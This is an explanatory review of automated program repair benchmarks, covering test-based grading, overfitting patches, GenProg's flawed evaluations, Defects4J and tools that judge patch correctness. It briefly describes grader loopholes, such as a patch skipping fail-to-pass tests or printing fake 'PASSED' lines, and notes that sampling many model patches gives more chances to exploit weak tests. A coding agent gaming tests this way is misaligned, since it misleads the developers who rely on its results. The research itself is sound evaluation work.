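# Benchmarks for automatically generated software repairs: what they have measured and what a standard for safety and maintainability would need

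## How a repair benchmark decides that a bug is fixed

Automated program repair is the use of software to write fixes for bugs. Its early tools, from 2009 onwards, searched through small edits to a program. Most current tools are **coding agents**, language models that read a repository (a project's source code and its history), edit files and run commands by themselves until they finish a task. Both kinds of tool produce a **patch**, a change to source code, here meant to fix a bug. A repair benchmark is a fixed collection of bugs with a procedure for deciding which ones a tool has fixed, so that researchers and companies can compare tools by a single number.

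Repair benchmarks have nearly always used tests to decide whether a bug is fixed. Tests are inexpensive to run and require no expert during grading, but each one checks only the inputs its writer chose.

### The parts of a task

Suppose a function, `absolute`, should return the absolute value of any whole number between minus one million and one million, but a bug makes it return negative numbers unchanged. A benchmark task for this bug has five parts.

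- The buggy program is the source code as it stood before anyone fixed it. Here it is a function whose only line returns its input.
- The bug report describes the problem in ordinary language, for example "`absolute(-3)` returns -3".
- The tests are short pieces of code that run the program on a chosen input and compare the result with an expected one. This task has two: 5 should give 5, and -3 should give 3.
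- The **reference patch**, or gold patch, is the human-written fix that the benchmark's makers treat as the right answer.
- The grading rule turns the test results into a verdict.

Real tasks are much larger. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. On average, the codebase has 438,000 lines, the report has 195 words, and the reference patch adds or removes 33 lines in one or two files, so finding the right lines is a good part of the work.

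Tools differ in what they receive. The older ones take the program and its tests as input. Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, describe the arrangement: the passing tests specify what to preserve, at least one failing test specifies the bug, and the tool looks for a change that makes them all pass. A coding agent working on SWE-bench gets the program and the report, but has no access to the tests that will grade it, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains. (SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software developers screened for fairness.)

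### The grading rule

The benchmark's makers run each test on the buggy program and again with the reference patch in place, then sort the tests by the results. **Fail-to-pass tests** fail before the fix and pass after it, so they check that the bug is gone. **Pass-to-pass tests** pass both times, so they check that existing behaviour still works. In the example, the test on -3 is fail-to-pass and the test on 5 is pass-to-pass.

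Write P for the buggy program, p for a candidate patch, P + p for the patched program, F for the set of fail-to-pass tests and K for the set of pass-to-pass tests. The rule is then:

accept(p) = 1 if every test in F and every test in K passes on P + p, and accept(p) = 0 otherwise.

A tool's score is the share of tasks on which accept(p) = 1, so an attempt that fails one test counts the same as no patch. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes the official SWE-bench procedure, in which a grading service applies the candidate patch and the developers' test changes to an old snapshot of the project and runs the tests.

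Even this simple rule has to be implemented carefully. The documentation of SWE-bench's *Harness API*, the software that does the grading, describes two precautions. The grader counts a skipped fail-to-pass test as a failure, because otherwise a patch could get full marks by causing every such test to be skipped. It also checks the log of test results against the exit status of the test command, because a patch can print its own "PASSED" lines into that log.

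### Plausible, correct and overfitting patches

Here are three candidate patches for `absolute`, each a replacement for its single line:

- Patch A: `return -x if x < 0 else x`
- Patch B: `return 3 if x == -3 else x`
- Patch C: `return -1.0 * x if x < 0 else x`

Patch A negates every negative number. Patch B returns 3 when the input is exactly -3 and otherwise leaves the bug in place. Patch C gives the right value, but as a decimal, 3.0. Python treats 3.0 and 3 as equal, so Patch C passes an ordinary comparison but fails a test that also requires the result to be an integer.

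| | Result for 5 | Result for -3 | Result for -7 | Verdict of the two tests | Verdict if the -3 test also checks the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 5 | -3 | -7 | fail | fail |
| Patch A | 5 | 3 | 7 | pass | pass |
| Patch B | 5 | 3 | -7 | pass | pass |
| Patch C | 5 | 3.0 | 7.0 | pass | fail |

A patch is **plausible** if it passes every test in the suite, as all three patches do with the two original tests. A **correct** patch is also right on the untested inputs. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017) describes such a patch as one that "fixes and only fixes the bug". Patches A and C are correct. Patch B repairs only one negative number out of a million, so it is an **overfitting patch**, meaning that it is plausible but wrong on behaviour that the tests do not check.

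Whether Patch C is correct is open to dispute. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *ComPass*, call a plausible patch correct when it is semantically equivalent to the developer's intended fix, and on a strict reading 3.0 is not equivalent to 3. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, call a patch correct when the patched program behaves as intended across its operating domain, which allows solutions that the developer did not write. The second standard seems better, since the bug report asked for an absolute value and 3.0 is one. But Patch C meets it only if no other part of the program needs an integer, which nobody can determine from the function alone. If a line elsewhere used the result as a list index, Python would stop with an error, and Patch C would have broken something that worked.

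### Two ways for a grader to be wrong

A benchmark can make a **false acceptance**, which is passing a wrong patch, or a **false rejection**, which is failing a correct one. The two original tests falsely accept Patch B. Once the -3 test checks the type, Patch C fails even though it satisfies the bug report. Patch B still passes because it returns the integer 3, so the stricter suite is less accurate than the original.

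Real tests contain such requirements. In one SWE-bench task, a user of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The test taken from the human fix passes only if the function issues a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers chose in a discussion the agent cannot read. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible to solve.

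Wu and colleagues point out that, for a fixed set of patches, adding tests can only remove patches from the accepted set, because any patch that passes the larger suite also passes the smaller suite it contains. False acceptances therefore cannot rise, and false rejections cannot fall. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the outputs the new tests require.

Those outputs come from the **oracle**, which is whatever decides the right answer. In the example, the oracle is the 3 that somebody typed into the test. It may also be a written specification, the reference patch or a human reviewer. Automatically generated tests still need an oracle. Yu and colleagues note that typical generators run the current program and record its outputs as the expected ones. On the buggy `absolute`, such a generator would produce a test whose expected output for the input -7 is -7. Patch A fails that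 test and Patch B passes it.

**Differential testing** uses the reference patch as its oracle, running two versions of a program on the same inputs and comparing their behaviour. If Patch A is the reference, any negative input other than -3 exposes the fault in Patch B. The comparison also flags Patch C because 7.0 is not identical to 7, although that difference is not a fault. Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish a discrepancy from an error, because calling something an error requires a judgement about what the task demanded.

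### Overfitting and contamination

Yu and colleagues define overfitting in terms of a program's inputs. For `absolute`, the buggy domain is the million negative numbers and the correct domain is everything from zero up. A perfect patch repairs the whole buggy domain and breaks nothing in the correct one. Incomplete fixing means the patch repairs only part of the buggy domain. They describe Patch B, which fixes only the input of the one failing test, as the worst case. Regression introduction means the patch breaks inputs that used to work. A patch that negated every number except 5 would repair all million negatives and pass both tests, but it would turn 7 into -7. Some patches have both problems.

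Every SWE-bench task has at least one fail-to-pass test. Jimenez and colleagues found that 40% of tasks have two or more, which leaves about 60% with exactly one, though one test may try several inputs. A median of 51 further tests per task check that earlier behaviour still works. The suites therefore test earlier behaviour much more extensively than the repair itself.

**Held-out tests**, which have no influence on the writing or choice of a patch, can expose overfitting. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues took the idea from machine learning, where researchers judge a model on data kept out of its training. They used two independent test suites for 998 buggy student programs, one to build the patch and one to judge it. For `absolute`, a held-out test on -7 is enough to catch Patch B.

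Coding agents often write their own tests, and once an agent has revised its patch in response to a test, that test no longer counts as unseen. Wu and colleagues ran an experiment on 449 tasks in which they checked models' patches against both model-written and withheld tests. Among the first patches that passed the model-written tests, 22% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33% from GPT-4o failed the withheld tests. After the models refined their patches further, these shares rose to 25.5% and 36%. *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (2025) reports that even a tool given the real tests can break other functions when it refines its code to pass them.

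**Contamination** is the presence of benchmark problems or their solutions in a model's training data. A model trained on the fix for `absolute` may reproduce Patch A from memory. The patch is correct, so it will pass even thorough tests, and the score will count recall as skill in repair. Overfitting can occur without such exposure, since a tool that was never trained on the bug can produce Patch B. Wu and colleagues insist on separating the two problems because a new task can have weak tests, and a task with excellent tests can have a solution that was in the training data. Better tests address overfitting, but addressing contamination requires newer tasks or evidence about what the training data contained. OpenAI cautioned in 2024 that the internet text used to train models probably included SWE-bench's problems, which come from public code.

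### Robustness, safety and maintainability

People who adopt a patch want it to do more than pass the benchmark, but the grading rule captures their other requirements unevenly or not at all.

A patch is **robust** if it also works on inputs the tests omit. Patch A is robust and Patch B is not, but both get accept(p) = 1 because the rule depends only on the tests in F and K.

**Robustness of a repair tool** means that the tool still works when someone rewords the bug report or rewrites the code without changing its behaviour. A benchmark that presents each bug in only one form cannot measure this, so researchers make equivalent versions of a task. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, define the loss of robustness as a tool's success rate on the original minus its average rate on randomly rewritten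 versions, with changes such as renamed variables, swapped if and else branches and inserted dead code. They ran four models in two agent frameworks on 54 tasks. Success fell by up to 6.7 percentage points, and the fall was statistically significant in 6 of 16 configurations. They chose the rewrites at random, so rewrites chosen to exploit an agent's weaknesses could lower success further.

*HEJ-Robust* (Rabbi and Yang, 2026) found much larger losses. It counted a bug as fixed if any of ten attempts passed. Renaming a single local variable cut the share of bugs fixed by the best of its five models from 24.8% to 12.3%. Those were older models trained specifically for repair and working on single Java functions, so the result is little evidence of how present-day agents would perform.

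A loss of this kind may occur because the tool reasons badly about unfamiliar code or because it remembered the familiar version. To separate these causes, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, reworded the reports, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote the code near the bug. The success of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points on SWE-bench Verified. It held steady on tasks created after the models' release, although the agents needed more steps. Memory therefore probably explains much of the fall on the older tasks, and a robustness test built on an old benchmark partly measures contamination.

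**Safety** means that a patch leaves no vulnerability, adds none and does not break what worked. Pass-to-pass tests check the last of these, but only for the behavior they exercise. Vulnerabilities affect the grade only if a test checks for them, as when a security benchmark supplies a **proof-of-concept input**, which triggers a known vulnerability. Ordinary test suites can miss vulnerabilities entirely. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found plausible patches that had introduced integer and buffer overflows. These errors occur when a number or a block of data exceeds its allotted space, and attackers can often exploit them.

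Even Patch A can be unsafe. In C, a version of `absolute` that accepts any signed 32-bit integer could receive -2,147,483,648, whose positive counterpart is too large for that type. On most machines, negating it gives the same negative number, and code that used the result as an array index could read memory outside the array. Neither of the two tests covers that input.

**Maintainability** means that other people can accept, read and change the code. The grading rule does not measure it, because accept(p) depends only on a patch's test results. A table pairing each of the million negative numbers with its opposite would get the same grade as Patch A. SWE-bench's grading code labels its pass-to-pass results "Maintenance", but there the word means that old behaviour still works. The practical standard is whether a patch is **mergeable**, meaning good enough for a project's maintainers to accept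 into its code. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) had maintainers judge this for patches that had already passed the automated grader. Ease of maintenance is also no evidence of correctness. Qi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which developers maintained patches from GenProg, an early repair tool, as accurately as human-written ones and with less effort. Those patches were wrong, as most of GenProg's output simply deleted functionality.

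## The first benchmarks and the finding that most passing repairs were wrong, 2009 to 2016

In 2009, researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of New Mexico introduced GenProg, which repaired C programs and became the early standard of comparison for other repair tools. It is named after genetic programming, a search method modelled on evolution that makes many random variants, keeps the better ones and recombines them. GenProg's developers assumed that a program with a bug in one place often has the right code elsewhere, so the tool only deleted statements and copied existing ones.

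### How GenProg searched

Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues (2012), in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, describe the version that most later work used.

1. GenProg runs every test and records which statements each test executes. A statement that only failing tests execute gets a weight of 1.0, a statement that both failing and passing tests execute gets 0.1, and a statement that no test executes gets 0.
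2. It makes 40 patches, each with one random edit. It picks a statement with a probability that depends on the weights, then deletes it, replaces it or inserts another statement before it. The new statement comes from the same program and may use only variables that exist at that point.
3. It scores each patch by running all the failing tests and a random sample of the passing ones. A test that failed originally counts twice as much as one that passed.
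4. It favours patches with high scores as parents. For each pair, it joins the two lists of edits and drops each edit with a probability of one half. It then mutates parents and offspring again to form the next generation.
5. It runs the full suite on the patches with the best sample scores and stops at the first patch that passes every test. Otherwise it gives up after ten generations or 12 hours.

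In practice the scores gave the search little guidance. Qi and colleagues point out that most bugs in the 2012 evaluation had only one failing test, so no partial repair could score higher than the unpatched program, and the search could easily become random. RSRepair, a later tool that replaced the genetic search with random search, reportedly found patches faster.

### The 2012 evaluation and the early C suites

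To collect bugs, Le Goues and colleagues searched the version histories of eight open-source C programs, totaling 5.1 million lines, for revisions that made a program pass tests it had previously failed. They treated each such revision as a human bug fix. To avoid favoring easy bugs, they kept every reproducible case, up to 45 per program, and ended with 105.

GenProg produced an accepted patch for 55 of them. The experiment cost $403 in rented computing, or $7.32 per success, rounded to $8 in the paper's subtitle. A successful search took 96 minutes on average. GenProg did worse on bugs whose human fix touched many files, but its success was not significantly related to the severity developers assigned.

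The collection had two weaknesses that mattered later. First, it was built by searching for revisions that made failing tests pass, and such a search also finds new features. Qi and colleagues concluded from the projects' records that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes in what the program did. Second, 68 of the 105 bugs and 45 of the 55 repairs came from two projects, the PHP interpreter and the image library libtiff.

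GenProg's developers and their collaborators later published two benchmarks, ManyBugs and IntroClass, which together contain 1,183 bugs in 15 C programs. ManyBugs has 185 bugs from large open-source programs, with whatever tests the projects' developers wrote. IntroClass has the 998 student programs that Smith and colleagues used, written for six homework assignments in an introductory course at the University of California, Davis. The model solutions are only 13 to 24 lines long, but each assignment has two independent test suites, which large projects almost never have.

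### What the archived patches did

By 2015, besides GenProg's 55 reported repairs, RSRepair's developers had reported fixing all 24 of the bugs they tried, and the developers of AE, a related tool that searches in a fixed order, had reported fixing 54 of 105. Qi, Long, Achour and Rinard, at MIT, ran programs with the archived patches on the original test inputs, compared the outputs with the correct ones, and found that most of the patches failed tests they had supposedly passed.

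The wrong repairs had passed because the harness that graded them was faulty. For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the conventional signal for "no error", so a patched program could write a wrong image, end normally and pass. For PHP, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP, and the harness ran it on the patched interpreter. A patch could break the interpreter badly enough to crash the script, and the harness would still record a pass because it checked only part of the exit code. On re-examination, the number of bugs GenProg had repaired fell from 28 to 5 for PHP and from 17 to 3 for libtiff, which accounts for all 37 of the bugs it lost.

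Qi and colleagues then judged whether the plausible patches were also correct. For each wrong patch they supplied a test that exposed the fault, so others could check the verdict. Such checks matter because two of those colleagues, Long and Rinard, were developing rival tools.

| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE | Kali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs attempted | 105 | 24 | 105 | 105 |
| Bugs reported fixed | 55 | 24 | 54 | – |
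| Bugs with a plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 | 27 |
| Bugs with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Plausible patches examined | 110 | 44 | 27 | – |
| Correct patches among them | 5 | 4 | 3 | – |
| Plausible patches equivalent to a single deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 | – |

Later papers often compress these results into one range. Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, credit Qi and colleagues with overfitting rates of 92 to 98%. Those figures match the share of attempted bugs for which a tool had no correct patch (22 of 24 for RSRepair and 103 of 105 for GenProg). They therefore include bugs for which the tool had no plausible patch at all, which is not overfitting. The overfitting rate is the share of plausible patches that were wrong. It was 95% for GenProg, 91% for RSRepair and 89% for AE, so the conclusion hardly changes.

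Nearly all the plausible patches were equivalent to deleting a statement or block, or inserting an early return. Often the failing test was the only one that exercised a feature, so removing the feature made all the tests pass. One libtiff bug was a faulty check for integer overflow. The patches deleted the check, which brought back a vulnerability that could let a remote attacker run code. Other patches broke routine functions, such as decompressing ordinary files.

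Qi and colleagues built Kali to test this observation. Kali can only remove functionality, by deleting a statement or block, forcing an `if` condition to be always true or always false, or inserting a return. It tries fewer than 1,700 such changes per bug and accepts the first that passes all the tests. As the table shows, it matched or beat every earlier tool on both counts. For two of its three correct patches, the developers had also fixed the bug by deleting an `if` statement. Qi and colleagues used Kali as a baseline and did not recommend it for repairing programs, though its patches often pointed to the code that needed changing. Its results showed that a benchmark cannot demonstrate that genetic search repairs anything if deletion does as well on it.

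They also reran GenProg after correcting the harness and adding the tests that exposed its wrong patches. It produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all wrong. After they added a test for each of those bugs, it produced none. The added tests stopped GenProg from accepting wrong patches but led to no new correct repairs, probably because its statement-copying edits could rarely express a correct repair.

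### Repairing with one suite and judging with another

Fixing a test harness makes its results accurate, but the tests can still miss bugs. Smith and colleagues measured how well repairs that passed all the supplied tests did on a separate, held-out suite. They gave GenProg and RSRepair (then called TrpAutoRepair) the tests that the course instructor had written from the assignment. They built the held-out suite mainly with KLEE, which analyses the paths through a program and generates inputs to cover them. Each tool made 62,240 repair attempts on 778 buggy programs.

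GenProg patched 60% of the programs and RSRepair patched 57%. The median patch from either tool passed every test used to generate it but only 75% of the held-out tests.

Patch quality depended partly on the visible tests. Smith and colleagues gave the tools a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the instructor's tests, and patches built with more of them passed more held-out tests. The trend was statistically clear but explained little of the variation between patches. The source of the tests had a larger effect. Patches built with the generated tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches built with the instructor's tests did on the generated ones. Part of that gap could arise because the instructor's suite is harder to pass, since swapping the suites also changed which tests were used to evaluate the patches.

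One student's program shows how generated tests can miss a wrong repair. The program was supposed to return the median of three numbers, but it failed one of the six generated tests, which used the numbers 2, 0 and 1. GenProg's patch passed all six by adding, in effect, the rule "if the second number is smaller than the first, return the third". That rule gives the right answer for 2, 0 and 1, and no other generated test has a second number smaller than the first. The original program had failed one of the instructor's seven tests, which cover six orderings of three different numbers, and the patched program failed two.

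When a program already passed most of its tests before repair, both tools were generally more likely to make it fail held-out tests it had passed than to fix ones it had failed. Trimming GenProg's patches to the smallest working edit made no difference. Combining several patches for the same bug by voting on the output helped only slightly, and only where the individual patches were poor.

The students overfitted too. After each submission, an automatic grader showed them how many tests their program had passed but not what the tests were. Many of their solutions passed the instructor's suite but failed parts of the generated one, and the difference between students and tools was not statistically significant. The comparison shows that a patch is not necessarily correct because a person wrote it. But these were beginners writing programs of about 20 lines, so it is not evidence that the tools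 could match professional developers.

### Why wrong patches come first

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, studied all the patches that a tool could have produced, whereas Qi's and Smith's groups had studied the patches that tools did produce. They used their own tools, SPR and Prophet, which make richer edits than GenProg, such as adding a condition to an `if` statement or swapping one variable for another. SPR orders its candidate patches by hand-written rules, while Prophet uses a statistical model trained on human patches. Long and Rinard ran both tools, with 16 search spaces of different sizes, on the 69 real bugs left in the 2012 collection after removing the 36 feature changes.

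Correct patches were rare. For 45 of the 69 bugs, no search space contained a correct patch. For 15 of the other 24, no space contained more than one, and the most for any bug was four. Wrong plausible patches were typically hundreds to a thousand times as common as correct ones. For PHP, which has 8,471 tests, far more than any other program in the set, they were only tens of times as common, and for three PHP bugs the tests rejected every wrong candidate that the tools tried.

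A tool that relies on tests alone is likely to return a wrong patch when many more wrong patches than correct ones pass the tests. If a search space has one correct patch and 500 wrong ones that also pass, a tool that tries patches in random order and stops at the first that passes will be right about once in 501 searches.

Enlarging the search space can bring in correct patches that were missing. Long and Rinard let the tools edit 2,000 suspicious statements instead of 200 and allowed more kinds of edit. The table compares this largest space with the standard one.

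| Tool and search space | Bugs with a correct patch in the space | Correct patch found first | Wrong patch found first | No plausible patch within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, standard | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| SPR, largest | 24 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Prophet, standard | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Prophet, largest | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

The larger space contained correct patches for five more bugs, but Prophet's correct repairs fell from 15 to 6. Testing the extra candidates took more time, so some searches timed out before finding any plausible patch. The larger space also contained more patches that were plausible but wrong, and the tool stopped whenever it found one of these before a correct patch. Weak tests added to the delay, because a tool has to run the whole suite on a wrong patch that passes but can stop at the first failure if a stronger suite catches it.

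Long and Rinard concluded that tools need information beyond the tests. Prophet's results support this, since its model, trained on human patches, did better than SPR's rules on the same standard search space. The evidence comes from two tools by the same researchers and one set of C bugs, so the exact ratios may not hold elsewhere.

### The defence, and what the field changed

GenProg's developers had acknowledged some of the limits. In their slides for GECCO 2012, a conference on evolutionary computation, they wrote that the 2009 evaluation used "small/toy programs" and made no systematic comparison of quality. Le Goues and colleagues wrote that developers must inspect and validate each patch, and left a study of patch quality to future work. They also cited evidence that even incorrect patches save developers time, and a survey that found 14 to 24% of human fixes to operating systems were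 wrong.

Human developers also make mistakes, but that does not justify an error rate of about 95% among plausible patches. Human review is a stronger defense, though its value depends on how many wrong patches a developer must read. Long and Rinard estimated that a developer who reads up to ten patches per bug from Prophet's standard search space would read 84 patches to get 16 correct repairs, or about five for each. Their estimate covers only the 24 bugs that had a correct patch in some search space, so in practice a developer would read more patches for each correct repair.

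Responsibility for the flawed harness was shared. Qi and colleagues understood from Claire Le Goues that libtiff's own developers had written the weak scripts. They also reported that the benchmark's maintainers knew of the errors and were correcting them, though the libtiff scripts still checked only the exit code when the paper went to press. Le Goues, one of GenProg's developers, in effect accepted the criticism and helped to measure the problem as a co-author of the Smith study. That study defended research on test-driven repair because most existing software has no formal specification to repair against.

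Reporting standards changed as a result. According to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020), researchers seldom judged repair tools by correctness before the Smith study and mostly counted plausible patches. Ye and colleagues describe how it then became common to compare each plausible patch by hand with the human fix and to report correct patches separately. Other researchers began to build automatic checks for correctness. The paper by Qi and colleagues began as a description of a new repair algorithm, and Fan Long recalled in a later talk that reviewers' comments had turned it into a study of plausibility and correctness.

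Choosing among plausible patches remained a problem beyond the tools that exposed it. Wu and colleagues caution that the ratios from SPR and Prophet apply only to those systems. They add that sampling many patches from a language model also creates more opportunities to select one that exploits gaps in the tests.

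## Defects4J and the attempts to tell correct patches from overfitting ones, 2014 to 2024

To choose the right patch among several plausible ones, researchers need an independent record of what the program should do. The C collection of 2012 was a poor source of such records, since a third of the changes it listed as bugs were deliberate feature changes. In 2014 René Just, Darioush Jalali and Michael Ernst published Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects that became the most widely used benchmark in repair research. For each bug it supplies the buggy and fixed versions of the program, the tests that trigger the fault, and the human fix, separated from unrelated edits.

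Version 1.2 has 395 bugs from six projects, including a charting library, a scientific computing library and a JavaScript compiler. Researchers refer to each bug by project and number, such as Chart-3. Version 2.0 added 11 projects and 401 bugs.

**QuixBugs**, published in 2017, is much simpler than Defects4J. It contains short algorithmic problems in Java and Python, each a single function. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which ten tools produced 338 plausible patches, most of them overfitting even on these simple problems.

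Defects4J includes a human fix for every bug, so it suited the new practice of reporting plausible and correct patches separately. The two counts can rank tools in opposite orders. In one collection of Defects4J patches, the 2017 version of the repair tool Nopol had 40 plausible patches, more than any other tool, but none was correct. ACS, a tool that repairs faulty conditions, had 21 plausible patches, 15 of them correct.

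Even with separate counts, the tools did best on the benchmark that everyone used. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention*, cite an experiment in which 11 tools did substantially worse on other suites than on Defects4J 1.2. In another test they cite, on about 200 newer Defects4J bugs, SimFix fixed none and CapGen fixed two. On the older bugs, SimFix's developers had reported 34 correct patches and CapGen's had reported 28. Yang and colleagues blame aggressive patch-filtering rules that suited the familiar bugs. The newer bugs may also have been harder, and these figures do not show how much each factor contributed.

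### Comparing patches by hand

As Ye and colleagues point out, the developers of a repair tool usually compared its patches with the human fix themselves, and they had an interest in the result. They called a patch correct if it was identical to the human fix or if they believed it behaved the same way. The tools also produced too many patches to check by hand, with more than 66,000 plausible ones in a single experiment.

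Careful readers can disagree about whether a patch is correct, as they did over the bug Chart-3. In this bug, the stored minimum and maximum of a data series become wrong when the program copies part of the series. The human fix clears both values in the copy. Three tools, Arja, DeepRepair and jGenProg, produced the same alternative patch, which recalculates both values when the program adds an item. Arja's developers called the patch correct, DeepRepair's called it overfitting, and jGenProg's could not decide. A panel of independent annotators also called it overfitting. After Ye and colleagues discussed it with the developers of DeepRepair and jGenProg, both teams agreed that the patch was correct.

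In 2019 Xuan-Bach Le and colleagues measured how often developers disagree about whether a patch is correct. They asked 35 professional developers to assess 189 patches and collected five judgments on each. All five judges agreed on 118 patches, or 62%. The majority verdict matched the original labels for most groups of patches, so reading the patches was a useful way to assess them. But the judges did not maintain the projects, and Wu and colleagues point out that the judges' consensus is an outside opinion about requirements that nobody had written down.

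### Testing against the human fix

An alternative is differential testing with the human fix as the reference. **DiffTGen**, which Qi Xin and Steven Reiss published in 2017, generates inputs to expose differences, and an oracle, usually a person, decides whether each difference is a fault. It found exposing tests for 39 of 79 suspect patches. Wu and colleagues caution against reading this as a detection rate, because the 79 were candidates for assessment and a patch with no exposing test may be correct or incorrect.

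Ye and colleagues automated the verdict as well, with a method they call **random testing with ground truth** (RGT).

1. They ran two test generators, EvoSuite and Randoop, 30 times each with different random seeds on the human-fixed program, which therefore supplied the expected results.
2. They ran every generated test three times on the human-fixed program and discarded any test that failed, since its result depended on chance or on outside conditions such as the date.
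3. They ran the remaining tests, about 4.5 million in all, on 638 patches from 14 repair tools. If a patch failed even one test, they classified it as overfitting.

Tool developers had labelled 381 of these patches as overfitting, and RGT caught 274 of them, or 72%. EvoSuite's tests caught 248 and Randoop's 118, with some overlap. DiffTGen caught fewer, 143, partly because it compares only output values and so has nothing to compare when a patched program crashes. RGT also counts an unexpected error as a difference.

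RGT's success depended on how much of the code the generated tests reached. Test suites that exposed a wrong patch covered an average of 84% of the branches in the buggy class, compared with 51% for suites that did not. For the JavaScript compiler, whose methods need complex inputs, RGT caught only 9 of 37 wrong patches.

The other 257 patches were labeled "correct". Of these, 160 were identical to the human fix apart from formatting and comments, and no RGT test failed on them. RGT rejected 16 of the remaining 97. Ye and colleagues inspected those 16 and found that 10 were labeled wrongly, and the developers who had assigned those labels agreed.

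Two of the ten were patches for Lang-43, a bug in code that processes quotation marks. The human fix inserts one statement inside an `if` block. CapGen's patches insert the same statement one or two lines earlier, outside the block, so it runs every time. The patches looked equivalent to the human fix, but ten generated inputs made the patched program run out of memory.

The other six disputes were false alarms:

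- For Math-73, the generator supplied a negative number as a measure of accuracy. Any programmer would know that the value must be positive, but the code did not enforce it.
- Two patches for Lang-7 raised the right error from a different function.
- A patch for Math-93 computed 15.104412573075518 where the human-fixed program gave 15.104412573075516. The human fix included an optimisation that looked up stored values for small inputs, so Defects4J had not fully isolated the repair.
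- For Chart-5 and Math-86, the fault lay partly in the human fix. The Math-86 patch reported an illegal value as an error, while the human fix silently ignored it.

Ye and colleagues put the false-alarm rate at 6 of 257, or 2.3%, but this is lowered by the inclusion of 160 patches that were copies of the human fix. Among correct patches that were written differently, the rate was 6 of 87, or about 7%. This rate matters more for an AI tool that solves a problem in its own way.

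RGT also needs a human fix, which exists for the bugs in a benchmark but not for a bug that is still open, so filtering patches for an open bug requires another method.

### Judging without a human fix

**PATCH-SIM**, from *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, relies on the idea that a correct patch should change what happens in failing tests and leave passing tests almost alone. The tool records the sequence of statements that each test executes before and after the patch. For two sequences a and b, it computes

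distance(a, b) = 1 − (length of the longest common subsequence) / (length of the longer sequence).

Suppose a test executes statements 1, 2, 3, 4 before the patch and 1, 2, 5, 4 after it. The longest subsequence they share is 1, 2, 4, so the distance is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. PATCH-SIM rejects a patch if the distance for any passing test reaches either 0.25 or the average distance for the failing tests. To add more tests, the tool generates new inputs and labels each as passing or failing according to which existing test it most resembles when run on the buggy program. This step, called TEST-SIM, needs no oracle but can mislabel inputs.

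One example is a patch for Chart-15, a bug that made a chart-drawing method crash on some data. A Java version of Kali, the tool that only removes functionality, made the method return immediately. All the tests passed because they checked only that no error occurred. But a passing test that used to draw a chart now drew nothing, so the sequence of statements it executed changed sharply, and PATCH-SIM could detect that the patch was wrong.

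PATCH-SIM rejected 62 of 110 incorrect patches from earlier tools and none of the 29 correct ones. In the same study, it rejected 16 of 194 human fixes (8%), including valid repairs that changed the path of execution. These results are compatible, because a tool that wrongly rejected 8% of correct patches would still accept all 29 about one time in twelve. The machine-made patches may also have been easier to recognise as correct, since repair tools of that period mostly made small edits.

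Other researchers trained classifiers on patches whose correctness was already known. *Automated Classification of Overfitting Patches with Statically Extracted Code Features* (Ye, Gu and colleagues, 2019) described **ODS**, which classifies patches without running the program. It turns each patch into 202 features, such as whether the patch wraps a statement in an `if` or moves existing code, and uses a model built from decision trees to estimate the probability that the patch is wrong. ODS classified 71.9% of patches correctly. It identified 70.0% of the overfitting patches, and 94.7% of the patches it rejected were overfitting. It was 138 times faster than PATCH-SIM.

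Those figures are hard to interpret because of the data behind them. The collection had 8,299 overfitting patches, all made by tools, and 2,003 correct patches, all written by people, so a classifier could do well partly by recognising human style. Because most of the patches were overfitting, a rule that rejected every patch would have been right 81% of the time.

### What happened when the patches changed

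Most collections of patches came from tools that stopped at the first plausible patch, so they contained only a narrow sample of what a tool could produce. Yang and colleagues instead used PraPR, which edits compiled Java code and is fast enough to try every patch in its search space. PraPR produced 1,988 plausible patches on Defects4J 2.0. At least two people compared each patch with the human fix, judging 83 correct and 1,905 overfitting.

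Several earlier findings did not hold on this set. Some checkers relied on the assumption that correct patches resemble the original code more closely than wrong ones do, which was no longer true. Learned classifiers did worse than on the data they were built for. Methods that run the program held up better overall, but their performance dropped substantially on patches with more complicated changes.

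Wu and colleagues report results for PATCH-SIM from a later version of the study. Among the patches it could process, PATCH-SIM rejected 210 of 493 wrong ones and 3 of 10 correct ones. This raised the share of correct patches only from 2.0% to 2.4%, which would have helped a developer very little. In the original evaluation, filtering had raised the share from 21% to 38% without rejecting any of the 29 correct patches. Ten correct patches are too few to estimate the false-rejection rate precisely, but the three rejections show that it is not zero.

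Any such filter needs two measures:

detection = wrong patches rejected / all wrong patches

retention = correct patches kept / all correct patches

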